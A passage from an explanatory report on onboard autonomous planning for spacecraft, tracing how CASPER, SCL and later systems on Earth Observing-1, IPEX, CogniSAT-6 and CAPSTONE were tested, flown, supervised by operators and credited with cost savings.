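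The remaining safeguards covered errors in the plan and problems that arose while SCL was carrying it out. Operating procedures called for a check that every command to turn the instrument on was followed soon enough by one to turn it off. SCL timed how long the instrument had been on and would turn it off if necessary. If SCL also failed, fault protection would shut the instrument down.

### What the planner could not decide

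CASPER could command the satellite only during periods called schedule windows. A typical test case had at most three windows in a week, two to seven orbits apart. The experiment had no control over the satellite between windows, so the software had to handle whatever state the satellite was in when a window opened.

People on the ground, rather than CASPER, used orbit software to calculate when the satellite would pass over a target and how it needed to point. They then sent this information up as a table. A prediction made two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, a significant error for an eight-second image.

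Operators had to send up the details of any follow-up image before the detection program ran, which limited how the software could respond to an event. When the program found heat at Erebus, it could request the second image, but people had already decided what that image would be. The scientists wanted to order images on the next five passes, or until an eruption stopped, but such requests were hard to support because they required accurate predictions several weeks ahead and space in a schedule that the operators shared with other users.

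Operators also managed the momentum of the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite. Earth Observing-1 had three wheels rather than four, which made this job harder, and the developers considered it too complex for CASPER's model.

The software was meant to delete images that were mostly cloud. When the team tested this function, they replaced the deletion with a dummy activity that did nothing, so a wrong decision would not lose an image. The satellite sent down both the image and the software's decision so that people could check whether the decision was right. These tests did not cover the deletion itself.

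### Choosing 2,400 tests

The team's main concern in testing was safety. According to Cichy and colleagues, missing an image would be unfortunate but tolerable, but endangering the satellite would be unacceptable. The tests had to show that CASPER's plans obeyed both its own model and SCL's, that SCL never sent a command that violated the satellite's constraints, and that the models included the constraints from the safety review.

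Each test covered seven days of operations and had 38 parameters. Of these, 22 described the satellite, such as whether an instrument was on or how many files the recorder held. The other 16 described the work, such as how long a target stayed in view. If each parameter had only two values, one normal and one faulty, there would be 2^38 combinations, or about 2.7 × 10^11.

The team had two months for testing and reserved two-thirds of that for studying results and repeating earlier tests after changes. In the remaining time, about ten computers working around the clock could have completed about 2,400 two-hour runs, or one for every 115 million combinations of parameter values. Even the 16 parameters that described the work had 65,536 combinations.

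The developers therefore started from a normal week and varied it, as the Remote Agent team had done. Engineers and operators gave the expected value of each parameter, an acceptable range around it and an extreme range where failures were most likely. The expected length of an image, for example, was eight seconds, and the acceptable range was four to twelve seconds. For each parameter, the developers then picked the expected value, the two ends of the acceptable range and the two extremes.

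In one group of tests, the team gave a single parameter an unusual value each time and kept the others normal, so the cause of any failure would be easy to find. Four unusual values for each of 38 parameters, plus one entirely normal case, made 153 tests.

Another group of tests covered combinations of values for two parameters. The 38 parameters form 703 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 17,575. Each test set all 38 parameters, so it covered one combination for every pair. By choosing the values carefully, the developers expected to cover every combination in fewer than 100 tests. Like the Remote Agent's tests of pairs, these could miss a failure that depended on three values together.

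Nearly all these tests included at least one abnormal value, so they provided little evidence about ordinary operations. The developers added tests with random values, usually close to the expected ones. They set the spread so that about 95 percent of values would be normal or at least acceptable, and they could change it to produce harder cases.

In other tests, conditions also changed during the run. The simulator could return a result slightly different from what CASPER had predicted, or change a reading at a chosen moment to imitate a fault. These tests were important for an onboard planner because a valid plan can become invalid an hour after it is made.

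Software checked the test results for crashes, broken constraints and missed goals. Most tests ran on 12 ordinary workstations, which were fast but used a different operating system from the satellite. To look for timing errors, the team had slower computers with the flight operating system and three testbeds with the same type of processor as the satellite.

*Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports that a new version of the software typically had to go through 100 full-system tests on workstations. Finding and fixing problems could take several hundred runs over weeks or months. A version moved to the next, more realistic testbed only after passing a set number of runs.

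### The review before and after each flight

About a week before each flight test, the experiment's developers and the satellite's operators agreed on a scenario. They ran it several times on the flight testbed and examined the results. CASPER had to produce a plan without conflicts, and the goals it scheduled had to make sense for the starting conditions and constraints. SCL had to send its commands on time and in a safe order.

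The operators sent up the software several days before each test and the goals a few hours before. In the meantime, the satellite kept taking images from ordinary timed commands while CASPER and SCL idled in the background. After each test, the operators reset the recorder's processor, which restarted with its original software. This returned the satellite to normal operation, so the operators had to make a new decision if they wanted to leave the experiment running.

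As on Deep Space 1, people had reviewed rehearsals rather than the plan itself. In the first imaging tests, however, the file of goals already listed the main activities, such as turning the satellite and clearing the recorder, which left little room for CASPER to produce an unexpected plan. In later tests, the result of the image analysis determined what the satellite did next.

After each test, the team compared the flight with the rehearsals, checking how many repairs CASPER made, how long each took, when SCL sent each command, and when the equipment received it. CASPER's telemetry packet had room for only 248 bytes, so it included the conflict and repair CASPER chose but not the alternatives. The team could still replay the decisions on the ground if it could reproduce the starting conditions. The full record of events between contacts usually took about a day to become available.

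The comparison soon showed that Hyperion and the other instruments were receiving some commands several seconds late. The rehearsals had missed this delay because the flight testbeds had only simulated instruments. After several more flights confirmed the delay, the team changed SCL's model to send the commands earlier. The developers had also guessed how long image analysis would take on the satellite, and they corrected the model once they had measured it.

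### From the first onboard plan to the twentieth experiment

*Validating the Autonomous Science Agent* (Chien, Cichy and colleagues, 2003) set out four stages of deployment. SCL would first fly alone, without permission to command the satellite. Next, the satellite would carry out a plan that CASPER had made on the ground. CASPER and SCL would then run on board in "shadow" mode, producing commands that people could inspect but the bridge would block. The software would take control only in the fourth stage.

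The actual tests followed much of this order, but SCL sent real commands in its first flight test, and NASA JPL's log does not include a shadow test.

| Date | Flight test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2003 | Cloud detection on board | Successful |
| 23 May 2003 | First use of SCL on board | Successful |
| 21 July to 13 August 2003 | Four plans that CASPER made on the ground | Successful |
| 29 October 2003 | First plan made on board: instrument covers, calibration and downlink | Successful |
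| 19 November 2003 | First attempt to take an image from an onboard plan | Recorder's processor reset |
| 8 to 29 January 2004 | Five images, each with a downlink | Successful |
| 17 March 2004 | First follow-up image triggered by onboard analysis | Successful |
| 25 March 2004 | Follow-up image and data selection | Data selection successful, follow-up failed |
| 1 and 7 April 2004 | Follow-up images and data selection | Both tests failed |
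| 29 April to 14 May 2004 | Four tests of follow-up images and data selection | Successful |

Progress was slow in 2003 partly because the ground testbed failed. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Operating the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the team was left with one that had only 32 megabytes of memory, too little for the whole package. It could run CASPER and SCL together, so those two flew first while the team built replacement testbeds.

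The first onboard plan, on 29 October, was deliberately simple. The operators had CASPER open and close the instrument covers, calibrate Hyperion with a dark image and send data to the ground. Three weeks later, the team tried to take a real image, but the recorder's processor restarted partway through.

The recorder's processor would reset if a memory-checking program did not run at least every eight seconds. The heavy work of recording an image, combined with a higher-priority program from the experiment, kept the check from running in time, and the processor reset. In response, the main computer switched off the recorder, which erased the experiment's software and logs. The engineers could not reproduce the failure on the testbed and found the cause by reading the code. They changed the flight software so that a delayed memory check would no longer trigger a reset. The satellite's main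 computer kept running throughout, as the team had intended when it chose the recorder's processor for the experiment.

The formal goal was 20 successful experiments, five each of four kinds: taking an image, sending it to the ground, choosing what data to keep, and choosing a follow-up image. The satellite had to take an image within two weeks of a request and send data to the ground within one week. At least one follow-up image had to come within 48 hours of the original.

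The five tests in January each counted twice, once for the image and once for the downlink, so they completed half of the 20. On 17 March, the satellite imaged Great Sand Dunes in Colorado, analyzed the picture for clouds and then took an image of Port-au-Prince in Haiti.

The next three tests went less well. On 25 March, clouds completely covered Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, where the software was supposed to look for ice, and the choice of a follow-up image failed. On 1 April, a timing bug made SCL record a successful copy of bands from the recorder as a failure. Two image analyses depended on that copy. SCL blocked the first, which CASPER had already committed to, and CASPER removed the second from the plan an hour before it was due. NASA JPL considers this a demonstration of how the layers kept the software safe. The layers responded correctly to the information they had, but that information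 was wrong, and the satellite lost a test that could have gone ahead.

On 7 April, the recorder's processor reset again after operators sent a routine command to clear counters. The original programmers had not expected so many commands to come from that processor, and a table in its memory had overflowed. The ground tests had missed the problem because they had not included the routine commands that operators sent in flight. The experiment could not run for several days.

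The last four of the 20 tests all succeeded. They covered sea ice in the Canadian Arctic, a lake in Wisconsin and Mount Erebus twice, ending on 14 May. NASA JPL's summary table lists the failed follow-up of 25 March as a success and omits the one on 14 May, but the log, which describes each test, supports counting the 14 May follow-up instead. The table and the log both list five follow-up images.

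The 20 experiments came from only 11 successful or partly successful flight tests, and the criteria did not limit the number of attempts. Between January and May, two of the 13 tests meant to count toward the total failed completely and one failed in part. The team lost test images and several days of the experiment's time to these failures, but the satellite survived, which also mattered to its operators.

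## Earth Observing-1: from experiment to routine operation, 2004 to 2017

The twentieth successful test, in May 2004, completed the experiment, but the team kept flying the software. According to NASA JPL, the mission adopted it as its primary operations system in November 2004 and ran it around the clock from January 2005. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the software had about a year of successful operation and 800 images behind it by then.

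Nobody had intended the experimental software to run the satellite full time, so it had not gone through all the tests that operational software normally gets. NASA JPL argues that it later reached the same standard through use and further testing.

The team also narrowed its tests of new versions. It found that repeating its large test program took months and revealed little, so for later releases it tested mainly the parts that had changed. It uploaded only four versions in about 18 months, because each took three weeks to transmit and days to check out. When a flaw appeared in flight between releases, operators could almost always work around it.

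JPL's developers spent long periods with the operators at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and each group learned the other's work. At first the team monitored every detail of the software's behavior. Later it monitored the software about as closely as it would a conventional satellite, and by 2005 it was moving toward "lights out" operation, with little human supervision. By then, some developers had become more cautious than the operators, who often pushed to use the software more aggressively.

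### Who made the schedule

In any 90-minute orbit, the satellite passed many targets but could usually image only one or two. Under the old routine, people chose among them each week, and flight engineers needed 67 steps to acquire one image, according to NASA. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues compare the old and new routines step by step in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, and the table summarizes their comparison. ASPEN is the ground version of CASPER.

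| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the requests | People | People |
| Choose the scenes | A US Geological Survey representative chose, and a weekly meeting confirmed the list | ASPEN chose the highest-ranked scenes that fit the constraints |
| Schedule downlinks, turns and reaction-wheel commands | People | ASPEN |
| Resolve conflicts | Software flagged them and a mission planner fixed them by hand | ASPEN on the ground, then CASPER on board |
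| Send up the work | A detailed sequence for one day | Goals: scenes, downlinks, turns and wheel settings |
| Make the detailed plan | People, before uplink | CASPER, after uplink |
| Respond to new findings | People chose a new target and sent a new sequence | Onboard analysis requested a follow-up and CASPER rescheduled |

People stopped picking scenes and fixing conflicts, but ASPEN did most of that work on the ground, before anything went up to the satellite. Automating the ground schedule also made it easier to change. When hardware problems closed two ground stations that normally handled over half of the satellite's contacts, the team built new schedules within hours.

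People also continued to check the work in advance. The ground software turned the chosen observations into goals and ran them on the testbeds before the operations team sent them to the spacecraft. Flight dynamics software on the ground still calculated each turn. Specialists still wrote the exact commands for manoeuvres that maintained the orbit, and ASPEN only reserved the time for them.

### What the planner could change without review

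The operators normally sent up a file of goals each day for the following day. CASPER filled in the details for the next 24 hours, taking about eight minutes per observation. It ignored new goals due to start within 40 minutes, since it might not have time to resolve the conflicts they caused.

No one reviewed the resulting plan before the satellite carried it out. If two activities conflicted, CASPER could delete a scene or even a contact with the ground, and it could put a deleted scene back if there was time and room. It could also replace a scheduled scene with a follow-up that the onboard analysis had triggered.

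*Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) gives a timeline of one such replacement during the test period. On 7 May 2004, the satellite imaged Mount Erebus at 13:40 GMT. By 14:47, the detection program had found increased heat. CASPER then spent 16 minutes replacing a planned image of the Italian volcano Stromboli with another of Erebus. News of the detection reached the ground at 15:58, almost an hour after CASPER had changed the plan, and the satellite imaged Erebus again at 20:10. Under the normal routine, a second image would have taken 12 to 26 days, although with considerable effort operators could speed this up for important targets.

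Scientists had set the priorities that put Erebus ahead of Stromboli. The team had the satellite point back at Earth and reset its wheels after every scene, so that CASPER could change the order of scenes without recalculating the turns. This added some unnecessary movement.

Such replacements were a small part of the work. NASA JPL's breakdown for August 2005 lists more than 2,700 images taken since the formal tests and about 300 cases in which the spacecraft's software chose a follow-up. Even if every one of those cases produced an image, people and ground software chose the targets of about eight in nine images.

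### Twenty-five anomalies

By July 2005, the software had acquired more than 3,000 images. Over 22 months, the team recorded about 25 anomalies, many of them minor. Four of them led to lost scenes, 11 in one case.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) divides the anomalies into modeling, software, operator and hardware errors. Modeling errors, in which CASPER's or SCL's description of the satellite was wrong, were the most common. Tran and colleagues blame the testbeds, because the mission had no realistic copy of the satellite and the developers had to write simulators, some of whose assumptions were wrong.

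In July 2004, a downlink failed because SCL's model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the right level before the transmitter could switch on. On the satellite, those readings were valid only after it was on. The testbed had no transmitter, and its simulator always supplied the "on" values, so every test passed. In flight, SCL blocked the downlink. It also blocked erasure of the images on the recorder because they had not reached the ground, and operators recovered them by starting the downlink by hand.

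The models also did not allow for everything people might do. In January 2005, operators turned on the transmitter themselves for an unscheduled contact. CASPER's model allowed the transmitter to switch on only if it was off, so CASPER found a conflict with the next planned contact and deleted it. The operators soon turned the transmitter off, but by then it was too late to restore the contact safely. The team removed the rule from the model after deciding this posed no risk to the satellite.

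The worst error came in February 2005. While trying to separate two overlapping scenes, CASPER left the satellite in an abnormal state that it could not correct. Every later scene conflicted with that state, so CASPER kept deleting them. Operators noticed only when the expected images did not arrive, and 11 scenes were lost before they stopped the software.

The team patched the scheduling program, but two overlapping scenes caused trouble again in June, when CASPER opened the instrument covers without scheduling the command to close them. The safety review had listed sunlight reaching the instruments as a hazard, so SCL would not turn the satellite with the covers open. It closed them before the next turn toward Earth, which also ended the conflict that had been making CASPER delete scenes. SCL's separate check corrected CASPER's mistake in this case, whereas SCL's own model had caused the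 problem in July 2004.

The software errors were ordinary programming mistakes. In early 2005, for example, a new program for summarizing images wrote its results into memory that CASPER was using, and CASPER crashed. Ground tests had missed the error because the testbed had no real data recorder to supply images.

Three of the 14 anomalies that NASA JPL describes in detail were operator errors, all between mid-November and early December 2004, just as the mission adopted the software. In the first, two procedures gave different memory addresses, so CASPER received a file of random values instead of the day's goals. It rejected the file and returned to its existing plan. In the second, one supporting activity in a late request fell inside the 40-minute limit, and the mission lost the scene. In the third, a planner gave two scenes the same file number, and the recorder could not store the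 second. In response, the team automated the procedures and added checks on the ground.

Hardware errors are rare on spacecraft, and the team did not focus on them. From late 2004 the team flew Livingstone 2, a successor to the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1, to detect such errors. Livingstone 2 could report a fault but not respond to it, and its model did not cover CASPER or SCL, where most of the problems occurred.

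In NASA JPL's timeline, anomalies were generally more frequent after a new software release. Each release included code that had never run on the satellite, and the testbeds could not reproduce all the conditions in orbit. The image-summary error came with a new version of the onboard software. In May 2005, CASPER stopped working after a newly automated ground procedure deleted the file of goals while CASPER was reading it, a combination nobody had tested.

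### How operators took back control

When CASPER stopped in May 2005, the satellite missed two scheduled contacts. Operators started the second one by hand, saw that every part of the satellite except CASPER was sending telemetry, and shut the experiment down to investigate. They could do this because the original flight software still accepted ordinary commands. They could also block the experiment's commands at the bridge without shutting anything down.

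Some recoveries were automatic. When CASPER crashed in early 2005, fault protection restarted the recorder's processor and the satellite returned to conventional control. The developers then looked for the cause by replaying telemetry on the ground and reading the code. If the error was in a model, they could send up a corrected file and restart the software, which was much easier than patching the program.

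The team also agreed in advance how long to wait for an explanation. After the recorder shut down during the first imaging test in November 2003, the team gave itself three weeks to find the cause by working through a list of checks. If that failed, flight tests would resume anyway, with the satellite imaging a ground station so that engineers could watch live telemetry. They found the cause after two and a half weeks. After the crash in early 2005, the operators suggested a limit of two weeks. Engineers could not reproduce that crash on the testbed either, but they found the error by examining the new code.

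### What the software saved

According to NASA JPL, the annual cost of operating the satellite fell from $3.6 million in fiscal year 2005 to $1.6 million in 2006. The mission manager attributed about $1 million of the reduction to the software.

Other estimates are similar. Sherwood and colleagues compared the two routines and put the saving at $1.02 million a year, $600,000 from mission planning and writing sequences and $420,000 from choosing observations. The flight operations team calculated the saving for each job, using actual spending where it could, and the mission kept to the new budget from October 2005 to February 2006. In *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues give a larger figure of $1.5 million, which includes savings from automation on the ground.

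A saving of roughly $1 million a year is therefore credible, but the estimates cover ASPEN and CASPER together and do not show how much came from planning on board. ASPEN chose the scenes and scheduled the downlinks, and a mission could use such a planner while people still approved each detailed sequence before sending it up. Sending goals did save some work, because the files went up automatically and operators no longer had to come in at weekends to load commands.

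NASA JPL also makes the much larger claim that the software could save $113 million over five years. Only $5 million of this is lower operating costs. The other $108 million is the value of extra science, calculated from what customers paid for images. Eight paid images a day at $1,000 each, for 25 working days a month, come to $2.4 million a year. NASA JPL then assumes that the software made the science ten times as valuable, which adds $21.6 million a year.

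The factor of ten comes from comparing data volumes. For volcanoes, ice and floods, the satellite collected 97,350 megabytes of data, and the software selected 837 megabytes to send to Earth. NASA JPL treats this 116-fold reduction as an equal increase in science per megabyte and uses ten as a cautious figure.

But sending less data does not necessarily produce more science. A short summary of where a volcano is hot may tell a volcanologist what she needs to know, and that could be extremely valuable on a distant probe with a slow link. It does not give a customer ten times as many images. At the same price per image, earning $24 million a year would require selling 80 images a day, and the satellite was taking about 16. Nobody had shown that customers would pay ten times as much for the same number of images. The $108 million is not a saving, and the evidence does not support it as an estimate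 of value.

Chien and colleagues wrote in a 2006 paper that the lower operating costs were instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007.

### Requests from other satellites and sensors

Once ASPEN could schedule requests without a meeting, the requests no longer had to come from people. In 2003, the team had begun linking Earth Observing-1 to other satellites and to instruments on the ground, in a network it called a sensorweb. Two NASA satellites, Terra and Aqua, covered most of the world several times a day at low resolution and could detect fires and volcanic heat. The Dartmouth Flood Observatory supplied flood alerts, and instruments on the Hawaiian volcano Kilauea measured gas, earthquakes and the tilt of the ground.

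A program on the ground compared these alerts with rules written by scientists. For Kilauea, which is often active, a scientist might require several confident alerts before requesting an image. For a quieter volcano, one uncertain alert might be enough. If ASPEN could fit the request into the schedule, it sent it to the spacecraft. CASPER could still reject the request, because it might have used the time or power for an image that onboard analysis had requested in the meantime.

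By 2006, the network had triggered more than 700 observations. For these, scientists had approved a rule and a priority but not the individual image. But most of the planning took place on the ground, so the arrangement relied on regular contact and would not suit a probe that communicates with Earth once a week.

The planner remained part of the system for another decade. Slides by Mandl, Ungar and colleagues (2016) include CASPER and SCL in the satellite's operations that September. The slides also describe several quick responses to eruptions. In March 2015, for example, the satellite took an image of the Villarrica volcano five days before Landsat 8 next passed over. NASA switched Earth Observing-1 off on 30 March 2017 because it lacked fuel.

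### The risk to an old satellite

Managers allowed the software on board Earth Observing-1 only after the satellite had completed its main mission. In *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems*, Freed, Bonasso and colleagues therefore count the satellite as only a partial exception to NASA's reluctance to fly such systems. They also count Deep Space 1 as only a partial exception, because the Remote Agent's role was reduced.

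In 2006, the developers wrote that an extended mission had allowed them to take more risk than they could have on a newly launched spacecraft. But NASA JPL points out that the mission had cost more than $100 million, so software that endangered the satellite would have been unacceptable however old the satellite was.

NASA stood to lose less than the $100 million, because it had already spent the money and achieved its goals. The satellite was designed to last one year, according to Via Satellite's *Orbital ATK Concludes 17 Years of EO 1 Mission Support* (2017), and by November 2004 it had been in orbit for four. NASA JPL estimated that a year of its images sold for less than the $3.6 million it cost to run. The developers had more at stake than the satellite's monetary value, because losing it would have been a severe setback for onboard planning everywhere.

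The satellite's age affected which failures the operators could tolerate. They could lose 11 scenes and image most of the targets again later, and they could plan to resume flying with an unexplained fault. Operators of a probe with one chance to photograph a moon could do neither. The flight record is therefore good evidence that a planner can run a satellite for years without destroying it, but much weaker evidence that managers would accept one during a mission's most important days.

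Planning did not get easier as Earth Observing-1 aged. A new mission designed for a planner from the start could avoid the slow processor and poor testbeds. Freed and colleagues suggest that the best source of trust in complex software may be a long history of use, preferably by many users in different applications. Earth Observing-1 gave its software that long history, but only on one satellite, with operators who had worked beside the developers for years.

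## Small satellites: onboard planning where a failure costs less

In 2013, engineers at JPL and California Polytechnic State University were preparing IPEX, a satellite that cost about $1 million, compared with $100 million or more for a typical NASA mission. JPL's project leader, Steve Chien, told Mustang News, the university's student newspaper, that the low price let the team "take risks that we really wouldn't do with a much more expensive satellite".

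If the price of a spacecraft were the main reason for requiring prior approval, operators of small satellites should have given it up sooner than operators of large ones, and on less evidence. IPEX's operators did give it up within months of launch. In 2025, the operators of CogniSAT-6, an Earth-imaging satellite, stopped approving a single decision in advance because they had no time to review it. CAPSTONE, a small probe orbiting the Moon, has designed manoeuvres on board, but its operators have not reported flying one.

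### IPEX: a planner within months of launch

IPEX (Intelligent Payload Experiment) was a CubeSat, a small satellite built to a standard size. It was a cube about 10 centimeters on each side, carried five cameras, and flew from December 2013 to January 2015. It was meant to test software for a proposed NASA mission whose instruments would collect far more data than its satellite could quickly send to Earth.

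*Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) describes how the ground and the satellite shared the planning. On the ground, one program worked out when IPEX would pass over the areas users had requested. ASPEN, the ground scheduler from Earth Observing-1, then built a baseline schedule covering several days. On board, CASPER revised that schedule if an activity ran long, used too much power or produced a larger file than expected. It could also add follow-up images when onboard analysis found something, and fill spare time with lower-priority images.

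If IPEX's memory filled up, CASPER could delete old data that was unlikely to reach the ground, a step that the tests on Earth Observing-1 had only simulated. Operators could configure this behavior. CASPER could also stop using the satellite's second processor when the battery ran low, until the battery recharged.

Operators on the ground still set the windows in which IPEX could take and process images. The board that carried the cameras and second processor produced electrical noise whenever it was on, which made it harder for the radio to receive commands. A planner that kept the cameras busy could therefore have made it hard for operators to regain control. Restricting imaging to set windows left quiet periods in which they could reach the satellite. The basic flight software also had a watchdog program, automatic restarts and its own means of running stored commands. Operators could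 probably have used these to return to ordinary sequences, although Chien and colleagues do not describe a case in which they did.

A bad plan could do only limited damage. IPEX could not point itself and relied on magnets to line it up with Earth's magnetic field, so CASPER could not turn a camera toward the Sun. A bad plan could still drain the battery, fill the memory or interfere with the radio.

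Chien and colleagues report no test campaign for IPEX's planner, CASPER, as large as the one for Earth Observing-1. CASPER had already been in routine use for nine years, but IPEX needed a new spacecraft model, and the model had been the most common source of trouble on Earth Observing-1.

The team did much of its checking in flight. IPEX ran image analyses on both of its processors, compared the results, and sent down a sample for people to examine. One program, which sorted pixels into ground, cloud, haze and space, was trained on four labeled pictures taken from a balloon. It was more than 95 percent accurate on two sample images from orbit but failed, as the team expected, over dark terrain and in strong sun glare.

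By April 2014, IPEX had operated autonomously for more than 40 days and met all its technology goals. It had taken more than 450 images, including at least 93 in response to its own analysis. That is about one in five, compared with roughly one in nine on Earth Observing-1 in August 2005. But Chien and colleagues list no anomalies, so we can't tell from their results whether the planner made fewer mistakes.

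IPEX reached onboard planning sooner after launch than Earth Observing-1, which had other work to finish first. IPEX had been built for this experiment and had no earlier mission to protect.

### CogniSAT-6: ninety seconds to choose a view

When Earth Observing-1 found an eruption, it had to wait hours to photograph the volcano again. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes how a satellite can respond during the same pass. The satellite photographs the ground ahead, analyzes the image and uses the result to aim its main instrument.

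CogniSAT-6 is a briefcase-size satellite launched in March 2024. According to JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter*, the company Open Cosmos built and operates it, and another company, Ubotica, developed its payload, which includes an AI processor. The satellite has only one camera, so it has to turn between the two pictures. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, it moves over the ground at about 7.5 kilometers per second. Ubotica's *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence* puts the start of the process about 90 seconds before the main picture. To avoid clouds, the satellite goes through these steps:

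1. It tilts the camera up to 50 degrees forward and photographs an area that it will reach about 90 seconds later.
2. It copies the picture to the processor. To save time, it copies only three of the camera's 32 color bands.
3. It starts turning back to look almost straight down. It does not wait for the analysis, because the turn takes 60 to 70 seconds.
4. A neural network marks the clouds. The software averages the result along the direction of flight, which leaves one row of values from left to right, and picks the clearest stretch. It has six seconds for all this.
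5. The software converts that stretch into a sideways angle, using values calculated on the ground. The satellite tilts to that angle and takes the main picture.

The ground calculates the angles separately for each pass because Earth turns underneath the satellite. Near the equator, the area in the first picture can move almost 42 kilometers in 90 seconds.

A person could approve the choice only if the first picture reached the ground, someone studied it, and an answer returned while the satellite was still turning. The turn takes at least two-thirds of the available time, and the satellite must also copy the picture and settle before it takes the next one. A continuous radio link would not solve this, because the links small satellites can use at any moment carry little data. Looking further ahead would allow more time but give a poorer picture, and the team wants to shorten the interval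 to about 60 seconds to improve the quality.

Operators can still approve a great deal beforehand, including the place and time of each run, the cloud detection program and the angles. There are so few angles that engineers can examine every one before the satellite uses any of them, which is impossible for all the plans CASPER might produce. The software also makes no decisions after the second picture. Operators would have almost no time to interrupt a run, but they can decline to schedule another. If the software chooses badly, the likely result is one cloudy picture.

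JPL and Ubotica began with tests on the International Space Station in 2022. Ubotica reported that later experiments on the ground and in orbit showed CogniSAT-6 could look far enough ahead to gain 60 to 90 seconds. Because the viewing angle was so steep, the color bands in early pictures did not line up, which disrupted the programs that compared them. The team switched to a cloud detector that needed only one black-and-white band.

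By 29 August 2025, the team had flown eight tests. In one, over the Democratic Republic of Congo, the satellite finished its turn with time to spare. These flights are good evidence that the steps fit into the available time, but eight are too few to show how often the software finds a clearer view.

The low price of CogniSAT-6 probably made it easier to get permission for the tests, but it does not explain why operators could let the satellite act without their approval. GOSAT-2, a much larger Japanese satellite that measures greenhouse gases, already routinely uses a similar method to avoid clouds. Operators can let a satellite of any price make this choice if the worst result is a wasted measurement.

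JPL's FAME project aims to connect satellites from several companies, so that when one detects an event, another can quickly observe it. *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's work with Open Cosmos, Ubotica, Loft Orbital and Hyspace. The plan relies on low-rate links, available around the clock, to send alerts down and new requests up. In 2025, the project was still preparing to demonstrate the combined network. If the second satellite arrives an hour later, a person would have time to approve its observation, so operators could choose whether to keep that step.

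### CAPSTONE: manoeuvres designed on board

CAPSTONE, a 25-kilogram probe the size of a microwave oven, left for the Moon in June 2022. The mission cost roughly $30 million, including the launch, according to SpaceNews. CAPSTONE tested the orbit that NASA had chosen for its planned Gateway space station. The probe needs small engine burns to stay in this orbit, at most one per revolution. After the main mission, its owner, Advanced Space, used it to test software that designs these burns.

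The software, called NNEP (Neural Networks for Enhanced Planning), uses a neural network to estimate a solution, whereas CASPER searches for one. Ré, Sullivan and colleagues (2022) describe the network's training in *Neural Networks for Onboard Maneuver Design*. For every planned burn over 15 years, they generated 500 cases in which the spacecraft was slightly off course. A conventional program on the ground calculated the right burn for each case, and the network learned to reproduce the answers. Its output was only three numbers, which gave the direction and size of the change in velocity.

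Ré and colleagues then simulated the full 15 years 100 times. The network kept the spacecraft close to its intended orbit, and its largest deviation averaged 554 kilometers, compared with 780 for the conventional method. It used slightly more propellant, enough to change the spacecraft's speed by 0.31 meters per second a year instead of 0.25. The team also tested the flight version with a simulated ground station, including a standby mode in which operators could send recovery commands while the network was inactive.

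A reviewer can spot a wrong rule by reading CASPER's model, but NNEP's network consists of 3,483 learned numbers that mean nothing individually. Advanced Space therefore added a program to check the burn after the network had designed it. According to the patent application *Neural Network Safety Check* (2024), the computer simulates where the burn would take the spacecraft and checks the result against preset limits, such as how close the spacecraft may come to another object, how much propellant it may use and how far it may stray from its path. It can also check whether the turn before the burn would expose an instrument to sunlight.

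If the burn passes, the spacecraft may execute it without approval from the ground. If it fails, the computer can try a simpler network, which is less accurate but can handle larger errors. The spacecraft can also coast while it waits for instructions, and on some missions it can move to a safer orbit first.

The check starts from the same estimate of position and velocity as the network. If that estimate is wrong, the simulation will also start from the wrong values, and a bad burn might pass the check. Earth Observing-1 had a similar weakness, because some of SCL's checks came from CASPER's model.

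Advanced Space (2024) reported two tests of NNEP on CAPSTONE. The first failed because of an incorrect file path. In the second, the network designed a manoeuvre and the Safety Check validated it. The experiments ran on an extra computer, which operators could use without interfering with the spacecraft's operations, according to SpaceNews.

Advanced Space's report does not mention an engine burn. *CAPSTONE* (Gardner, Cheetham and colleagues, 2024) describes NNEP as technology for "autonomous maneuver planning and execution", but its account of the flight test covers only manoeuvre design. The published evidence therefore shows that the CAPSTONE probe computed and checked a manoeuvre, but not that it carried it out.

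NASA later tested a different planner, its autoNGC software, on CAPSTONE. The software calculates burns with a conventional targeting method instead of a neural network. Pritchett, De Vries and colleagues presented the results in July 2026 in *Navigation and Maneuver Planning Results from the autoNGC CAPSTONE Flight Test*. The team had tested the software in simulation, on a flight-type processor and on a ground copy of CAPSTONE's electronics. In flight, a ground command started the planner and supplied its settings, and the operations team had already set the burn time.

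The planner produced four plans in March 2026. All have the number 184, which suggests that they were successive plans for the same burn.

| Last data used | Error in estimated position | Error in estimated velocity | Planned change in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 81.9 km | 107.4 cm/s | 84.7 cm/s |
| 6 March | 28.9 km | 16.2 cm/s | 48.2 cm/s |
| 8 March | 39.1 km | 15.7 cm/s | 40.0 cm/s |
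| 9 March | 24.7 km | 5.3 cm/s | 28.0 cm/s |

The first plan called for a burn three times as large as the last plan did. Advanced Space's process on the ground required uncertainties of no more than 10 kilometers in position and 10 centimeters per second in velocity, and only the last velocity estimate met its limit. When Ré and colleagues simulated NNEP, they assumed even smaller errors, about 1 kilometer and 1 centimeter per second, so their good results depended on better navigation than autoNGC had in these tests.

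Pritchett and colleagues confirmed on the ground that the onboard plans would have kept CAPSTONE in its orbit, which was their criterion for success. They do not report that the probe carried out any of these plans. Advanced Space kept designing manoeuvres on the ground, and NASA's team sent the details to the probe so that its navigation software could account for them. Operators had no control to take back because the ground still controlled the burns. NASA says it ended its work on CAPSTONE in June 2026, but Advanced Space is keeping the probe as a testbed.

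### Plans, camera angles and engine burns

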